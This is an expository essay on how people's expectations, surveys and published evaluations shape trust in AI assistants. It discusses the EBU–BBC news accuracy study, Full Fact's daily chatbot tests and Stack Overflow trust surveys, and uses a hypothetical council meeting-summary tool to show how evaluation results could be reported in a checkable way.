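The first row may understate the role of quality, because the grades were noisy and noise pulls correlations towards zero. GPT-5's grades had a correlation of only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. The last row is less surprising than it looks, since saying that a model exceeded your expectations is close to saying that your opinion of it rose. The second row is more informative. People thought better of the model when they felt more capable, and feeling more capable was only weakly related to how well they had done.

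Expectations also affected how people worked. On the initials task, the undersold group wrote longer messages and treated the exchange more as a collaboration. The oversold group's submissions were about twice as close to the model's own wording. People who expected more seem to have relied on the model more heavily, although the two groups were also using different models. The effect may have been strongest on this task because it was so open-ended, or because everyone did it last and the effect had built up over the session.

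Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure voters' expectations. This conclusion goes beyond what their experiment shows in the case of Arena, which hides the models' names until after the vote. Reputation can affect those votes only if voters recognise a model by its style. The finding applies more directly to ratings inside a product, where users know what they are using and have usually seen it advertised.

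### Do people distrust AI on subjective tasks?

All of these participants already had a response in front of them. Older research suggests that whether people want to consult an AI system at all depends on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, online ads offered advice from either a person or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the ad for the human adviser and 1.6% on the ad for the algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

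The researchers attribute this to how subjective a task seems. When they made stock prices seem more subjective, by describing them as a matter of feelings and intuition instead of numbers, people relied on an algorithm's forecast only about half as much. The description made no difference among people who had first read that algorithms can make art and music and recognise emotions.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion shrank over time to almost nothing in the most recent years, especially when people judged competence, and was smaller in more realistic studies.

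Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), groups 163 studies by task instead of by year. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal approach. MIT Sloan gives the examples of forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. In all other cases people preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. The two results are compatible. As AI improves, people may see it as more capable than humans at more tasks, which would lower average aversion but leave it unchanged where people want someone to consider their particular situation.

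Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no clear aversion to chatbots when people judged finished answers. She asked 349 people in the UK to mark five answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect. She told some that economists had written the answers and others that chatbots had, but the answers were identical. On questions she classed as subjective, people marked answers attributed to economists correct about 3 percentage points more often than those attributed to chatbots (95% interval: −4 to +9 points). On objective questions, they did so about 1 point less often.

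This test was more favorable to AI than the dating ads were. Even the subjective questions had one answer that at least 70% of academic economists accepted, and participants earned 50 pence for each correct verdict, so they had reason to look at the content and ignore the label. Someone deciding whether to click on an ad has no content to look at. Similarly, a resident may be reluctant to let the council tool choose which hearing to attend on her one free evening, yet believe its explanation of the bike lane once she has read it. A tool can therefore have few users, and those users can still trust it too much.

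### What carries over to open-ended responses

In these experiments, people responded to things they could easily see, such as length, fluency, links and a product description, and these had little to do with how good the response was. This doesn't depend on the question having one right answer. A long, smooth summary of a council meeting will probably impress residents for the same reasons that a long explanation of a wrong exam answer impresses people. The ratings of the *Meditations* also suggest this.

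The benefit of sources carries over only in part. Opening a source helped people correct Theta, but having the original on the screen didn't lead readers to rate the faithful *Meditations* more highly. The results most likely differ because of how much work the comparison takes, though one study also scored people's answers and the other their opinions. If so, sources will help residents check the facts in a summary, such as votes and dates, but will help them much less in judging whether it covers the right things.

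When many responses are acceptable, a tool that expresses doubt should give the specific reason, for example that a speaker's name was inaudible. In reply to a physics question, "I am not sure" means that the answer may be wrong. At the top of a summary of a recorded meeting, the same words could mean that the recording was poor or that other readers would have wanted a different emphasis. Only the poor recording is a reason to check the summary.

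Overreliance is harder to define when many responses are acceptable. Anyone who accepted a wrong answer from Theta made a mistake, but a resident who follows the council tool's advice to attend the planning committee has not made one just because the budget hearing would have been equally good. For open-ended responses, researchers can count reliance as excessive only when a response breaks a stated requirement or poorly fits what the user said she wanted. An experiment on the council tool could test for such reliance by giving some residents a summary with a false vote count and others a summary that omits an item they had said they cared about.

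Misplaced trust also matters more when the result depends on the user's decision to accept or reject an answer. With Theta, that decision determined whether the user was right. In the experiment with oversold models, the model did most of the writing, and people who expected too much of it produced work that was no worse. Residents are mostly in the same position as Theta's users. If a summary gives the wrong deadline for comments and a resident accepts it, nothing else will catch the error before the deadline passes.

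### From one session to months of use

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study typically spent about 15 minutes on it, and those in Morabito and colleagues' study completed three tasks in one session. Their first impressions could fade with more experience or become habits. The decline in aversion over two decades doesn't show which happens, because it compares different people in different years.

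In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed people, mainly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of LLMs. After experiences with hallucinations (plausible but false statements), 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Some in the last group had apparently lost trust while reading an example in the survey. About one in ten said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. The survey collected self-reports at a single point in time, and people who say they have become more careful may still not open the sources.

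Long use can correct a user's trust only if she finds out when the system was wrong. In an invented example, a resident reads an AI summary of a council meeting every week, and one summary in ten leaves out something she needed. Every three months she compares one summary with the meeting's recording. After a year she has read about five faulty summaries, but there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of her four checks has found an omission. She could therefore go on for years believing the summaries are more complete than they are.

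### What a user rating is evidence of

Before using residents' ratings as evidence of quality, a builder should find out which faults lower the ratings. The builder can take a good summary, add one fault at a time, show each version to a different random group of volunteers, and tell them about the faults afterwards. Suppose 100 residents rate each version from 1 to 5, with these invented results.

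| Version of the summary | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 |
| With unexplained jargon | 3.4 |
| With a wrong vote count | 4.1 |
| With the public comment removed | 4.3 |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a difference of up to about 0.3 between two groups could be chance. Jargon clearly affects the ratings. There is no sign that the wrong vote or the missing comment does, so a high average is weak evidence that a summary reports the vote correctly or includes the comment. The builder should therefore ask residents separately whether they understood the summary and whether they found it useful, because "How good was this summary?" also invites them to judge its accuracy.

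Both groups in an A/B test should read the same neutral introduction. If the builder announces version B as its most accurate yet and says nothing about version A, any difference in their ratings may partly reflect the announcement. The builder could also ask residents beforehand how good they expect the summaries to be, as Morabito and colleagues recommend, and take the answers into account.

Rising expectations can also distort a trend. If residents come to expect good summaries, monthly satisfaction could fall even as the tool improves. The builder can test for this by mixing a few summaries from the first month into every later survey, without indicating their age, and asking both new and regular users to rate them. If regular users rate the old summaries lower over time but new users' ratings hold steady, the regular users have probably raised their standards.

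## Reporting evaluations that users can check

Residents can check little of a summary's quality for themselves, so much depends on what the builder tells them about its tests. Even an honest figure can differ from what a resident experiences. Suppose people check 200 of the council tool's summaries and find 184 acceptable, or 92% (all figures about the tool are invented). The Wilson interval shows how far that percentage could be off by chance:

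(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.92, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 87% to 95%. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 100%. If all 200 summaries had passed, it would give an interval of zero width, as if the tool could never fail, while the Wilson interval would run from 98% to 100%.

If failures are independent, a resident who reads 20 summaries has an 81% chance (1 − 0.92²⁰) of seeing at least one unacceptable summary, or 64% and 93% at the two ends of the interval. She may decide that the builder lied about the 92% if she notices a false vote count in her eighth summary, or think the figure is too low if she notices no errors.

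Failures may also cluster. Suppose all 16 bad summaries came from the 40 meetings held in a hall with poor microphones. A resident who follows the committee that meets there can then expect eight bad summaries in 20, while a resident who follows another committee can expect none. The overall figure of 92% is correct but doesn't match either resident's experience, so the builder should report results separately wherever failures cluster.

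### A model report

A useful report gives readers enough detail to decide whether the result applies to them. The builder's report could look like this example, in which every detail is invented.

| Item | What the builder publishes |
|---|---|
| Result | 184 of 200 summaries were acceptable (92%, with a 95% interval of 87% to 95%) |
| Sample | One summary by version 3.2 for each of 200 randomly chosen public meetings, checked in November 2026 |
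| Standard | A summary must report every vote correctly, add nothing false and stay under 300 words. It may use any order, tone or emphasis |
| Judges | Two city clerks, working separately with the minutes and the recording. The builder paid them |
| Disagreement | The clerks disagreed on 12 summaries. A third clerk accepted 6 of them and rejected 6 |
| Faults | 5 summaries misreported a vote, 8 added something false and 3 were too long. None had more than one fault |
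| Also counted | 118 of the 184 acceptable summaries gave the main points of public comment, which the standard doesn't require |
| Not tested | Recommendations, conversations, repeated runs, and whether residents understand the summaries |
| Expiry | When the builder changes the model, its instructions or the transcription software, and on 1 June 2027 at the latest |
| Records | Anyone can download the summaries and the clerks' verdicts, with links to the minutes and recordings |

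Disagreement between the clerks could change the result about as much as chance could. The result would have been 89% if the third clerk had rejected all 12 disputed summaries and 95% if she had accepted them all. The line about the judges lets readers allow for possible bias, since the clerks work for the council and the builder paid for their time.

Few residents will read the whole table, so the builder could put a shorter version next to each summary: "City clerks checked 200 summaries in November. About one in 12 broke a rule, and one in 40 got a vote wrong." Residents can act on this more easily than on "92% acceptable", because they learn which error to look for and how often to expect it.

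The public records make the rest believable because anyone can use them to recheck the summaries. Suppose the clerks had been careless and a tenth of the summaries they accepted were bad. Someone who rechecked 10 accepted summaries at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one bad summary, and rechecking 30 would raise the chance to 96%. One local reporter could do this in a few days for everyone else.

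### Scores that expire

The expiry line follows a proposal in *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (July 2026). Gilda and Gilda argue that a score is a claim about a system and should carry a label with the strength of the evidence, the conditions it covers and the date after which someone should repeat the test. Scores go out of date because test questions leak into training data, companies update their models, and users start asking for different things. After the date, the old score becomes uncertain, though nobody has disproved it.

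One approach sorts evidence into four tiers and caps the reliability of each. The cap is 0.70 for ratings by LLM judges or crowd workers, 0.85 for structured rubrics and automatic scores, 0.95 for controlled human evaluations and A/B tests, and 1 for mathematical proofs. Crowd ratings might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study for months and a proof indefinitely.

Gilda and Gilda also object to averages that hide a serious weakness. In their example, a model scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.95 on fluency, 0.88 on coherence and 0.41 on factuality. The average is 0.79, but fluency is of little use when the facts are wrong. When one quality depends on another, they recommend using the lowest score by default, and always stating how the scores were combined. On a public leaderboard of 54 models and ten tests, no model was in both the top five by average score and the top five by lowest score.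 This result is less striking because the tests use different scales. One of the lowest scores they mention is a BLEU score of 0.26 for translation, which isn't comparable with 26% correct answers on an exam, so ranking by the lowest score may partly have ranked the models by translation.

They anticipate the objection that expiry dates would reward teams for rerunning old tests just to get a new date. They answer that repeating a weak test only renews weak evidence. This answer doesn't cover a strong test whose questions have become known. If the council tool's builder adjusted the tool until it did well on the 200 published meetings, careful clerks could grade those meetings again and produce a newly dated score that was much too high. The builder should therefore renew the result with new meetings, which the council keeps supplying.

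The exact limits are also hard to justify. The 0.70 limit for LLM judges is based partly on a finding about how faithfully models' written reasoning reflects what they compute, which is a separate question from whether a judge's verdicts are right. Gilda and Gilda describe the tiers as defaults that the research community would have to adjust. The June date in the model report is also a guess, so the result expires earlier if the tool changes.

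Their own experience supports publishing the underlying records. While they were building software to compare AI agents, a mismatch between two of its parts caused it to record every failed script as a success. Ordinary software tests didn't reveal the bug, which they found only by going through the database.

### How journalists graded AI answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest outside evaluations to cover several countries. In 14 languages, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions, based on what audiences search for, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible, and lifted any technical blocks that normally kept them from accessing it. The broadcasters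 collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant had written which.

The journalists looked for five kinds of problem: inaccurate facts or quotations, claims that the cited source didn't support, opinions presented as facts, opinions the assistant had added and attributed to the broadcaster, and too little context for a reader who didn't know the subject. For each, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

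They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| **All four** | **45%** | **31%** |

Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, with little difference between the four assistants (18% to 22%). The 45% also includes answers with other problems, such as missing or faulty sources, which were the main reason for Gemini's poor result. Some of the inaccuracies were basic: in late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death.

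Journalists in the study judged answers without a reference answer, so two very different answers could both pass. They also didn't mark assistants down for using other publishers' reporting. An answer to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" could present the dispute in many ways, as long as it separated opinion from fact and gave enough background. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 40% of answers to that question, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

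But "enough background" is partly a matter of taste. Copilot's answers tended to be shorter, and journalists found significant problems with context in 23% of them, the highest rate of any assistant, though some broadcasters saw the brevity as an advantage. A second journalist might have graded many of these answers differently, and the study's methods don't include a measure of agreement between independent raters. Project teams rechecked every significant issue a journalist reported, which removes false alarms but does less to find problems the journalist missed.

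The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. That is a reason to look at their examples, which they published with the prompts and sources, but it doesn't make the examples wrong.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. On BBC questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The comparison is still rough. The second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first had mostly used paid ones, which should have made the second round's results worse. The second round also had fewer questions about breaking news, which should have made its results better.

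After the 2025 study, the EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Companies have released new models since, so the 2025 percentages aren't a good basis for choosing an assistant today.

Reuters asked the four companies to comment on the findings, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The EBU–BBC study cites earlier research in which OpenAI, one of the four, argues that models guess because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, which fits this explanation, but the explanation doesn't answer any particular criticism. A useful reply would name the verdicts that a company disputes, much as the operators of Chatbot Arena disputed their critics' figures.

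### The same questions every day for ten weeks

The EBU's design can't show whether an assistant that gets a question wrong one day, such as who the pope is, would get it right the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Its team asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

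| Criterion | What Full Fact looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Good sources, stated uncertainty, and a clear line between fact and opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and a warning when it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer on different days and in response to different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balanced answers on democratic questions that don't spread misinformation |

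The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

Full Fact wrote benchmark answers in advance and published them with the questions. Grading against any reference answer risks penalising good answers that differ from it. The criteria reduce this risk because "materially the same" allows different wording, and balance doesn't require a particular conclusion. It is fair to mark down answers that left out the rules for Scotland or Wales, because a reader there could follow the wrong ones. Material differences are harder to define on a contested subject. Two balanced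 answers about voter ID could put different arguments first, and a strict grader might call that inconsistent.

Repeating the same questions daily gives good evidence of a chatbot's consistency but little evidence of its breadth. If Full Fact tested five chatbots, as Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports, asking its 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce up to 7,700 answers. A chatbot could answer all 22 reliably and still be poor on housing law. The EBU's study had 30 shared questions, only eight more, although asking them in many languages added a different kind of variety.

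Full Fact cites a BBC interview in which the head of Microsoft AI said there was broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors. The remark supports outside testing in general but isn't a response to this test. Full Fact plans further assessments over the following year, which could show whether the companies have fixed the outdated answers.

### What surveys say about trust

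Surveys of trust need the same care as evaluations, because small changes in the question can change the result. In its *Developer Survey 2025*, the programming site Stack Overflow asked "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" and specified "as part of your development workflow". Of 33,244 people, 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy (26.1% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly") and 33% trusted it (29.6% "somewhat" and 3.1% "highly"). About a fifth took neither side. A year earlier, 31% had expressed distrust, according to Tech Brew (2025).

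A year later, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* reported that 87% of developers had some level of trust in AI output. But the survey had changed the possible answers and removed the word "accuracy" from the question. The new wording was "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", still in relation to the person's workflow.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 people |
|---|---|
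| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it". A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 because she had to check everything could choose the top answer in 2026 without having changed her mind, so the two surveys can't show whether trust rose. Stack Overflow has also given the 2025 figure as 33%, as 31% in the 2026 survey, and as 29% in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The new answers are more informative, though. Nearly half of developers said their trust depends on being able to check the output, which is roughly what calibrated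 trust requires.

Our World in Data points out that these respondents aren't a random sample of developers, because people who often use Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

Surveys of the general public cover still other questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects several. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said such products make them nervous, so at least 11% agreed with both statements. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, while 53% said they trusted it for work.

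BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of adults in Britain, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information. A fifth of the news answers in the EBU's own study had significant inaccuracies, so complete trust seems too high, at least for news. A single national figure for trust would not show this problem, because it would combine these people with others who trust AI too little.

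None of these results shows that poor evaluation caused distrust. Respondents weren't asked whether they had read an evaluation, and most probably hadn't. In the 2025 survey, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", which is a more direct reason for doubt. Worries about jobs or privacy could also affect the answers. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trust AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. But use may build trust, people who trust AI may use it more, or both may depend on having tasks that AI does well.

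Good evaluation may cause some distrust. For example, a reader who learns from the EBU's study that assistants often cite sources badly has good reason to trust their citations less.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

The council tool's builder would have to run an experiment to find out how a published evaluation affects trust. The builder could randomly divide residents into groups, show each group different information about the tool, and then give everyone some sound summaries and some with a planted error. It would tell residents about the errors before anyone acted on them. The results might look like this (invented figures).

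| Information shown | Would rely on a sound summary | Would rely on a faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
| "92% of summaries are acceptable" | 85% | 75% |
| The same, plus a note where a vote count is doubtful | 82% | 40% |

Showing residents only the percentage raises their reliance on both kinds of summary by 15 points, so they are no better at telling the two apart. Higher trust can still be an improvement if they had trusted the tool too little. The notes help by warning residents about particular summaries.

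Published scores probably have the effect described in the table's second row, since inaccurate descriptions that included scores changed people's opinions of AI models in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues. A published score can therefore correct a wrong general impression, or create one if it is inflated. Separate scores for each function or type of meeting should help more, because a resident could use them to judge when to be careful, but the experiment didn't test them.

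A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" can't help anyone tell a good response from a bad one if it appears on every response. At best it lowers trust in all of them. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, examined whether people feel influenced by disclaimers at all. The study collected 378 ratings from 52 people of short passages about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top.

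Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.40 for bold text, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for small print, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But participants who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at an average of 3.12, so they can't all have understood the question, and the ratings are weak evidence about any format. Some participants wrote that a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits, which is worth testing in a larger study. These results don't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that disclaimers create overconfidence, because the study mainly compared reported influence and didn't divide the passages into accurate and inaccurate ones.

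A warning that varies with the response has better support. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged answers more accurately when the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability. Sources can also help, but only if people open them. Although 93% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey called source attribution at least somewhat important for trusting AI (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*), most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source.

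Users don't have time to check answers themselves. Better labels can't solve this problem, but independent testing can help. Journalists in the EBU study said checking a single answer could take several hours. An outside tester can do this checking once for everybody and has less reason than the builder to hide a bad result. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises a benchmark that others can audit, which matters because independent testers also make mistakes.

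Outside tests can still leave the public confused. On 28 August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake images, wars and royal disputes. Two days later, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) described a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news. The chatbots tested had mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results had done worse. Both reports can be right, since the tests covered different falsehoods. A reader who saw only one headline could trust chatbots too much or too little, so any account of a test should state its limits near the top.

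Neither the EBU nor Full Fact measured whether its findings changed what readers did. Independent testing is the best of these remedies for producing a trustworthy figure. It is reasonable to expect that it would also improve calibration, but there is no direct evidence of this. Independent testing could also improve the systems. The BBC's results improved after its first round, though the companies were updating their models anyway.

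Some indirect evidence supports letting users set their own criteria. In Pan and colleagues' work, a rule matched a person's overall choice much more often when it used her own scores instead of other people's. This shows a better fit with what a person wants, but it is not yet evidence about her trust. With the records from the model report, each resident could calculate the result that matters to her.

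| What a resident requires | Summaries that pass |
|---|---|
| Correct votes only | 195 of 200 (97.5%) |
| Correct votes and nothing false | 187 of 200 (93.5%) |
| The builder's full standard | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| The full standard and the main points of public comment | 118 of 200 (59%) |

A resident who mainly wants to know what her neighbours said at the meeting should trust the tool much less than she would from the 92% alone. She can find this out only because the clerks counted public comment, which the standard didn't require. Before the clerks start reading, the builder should therefore ask residents what they want to know.
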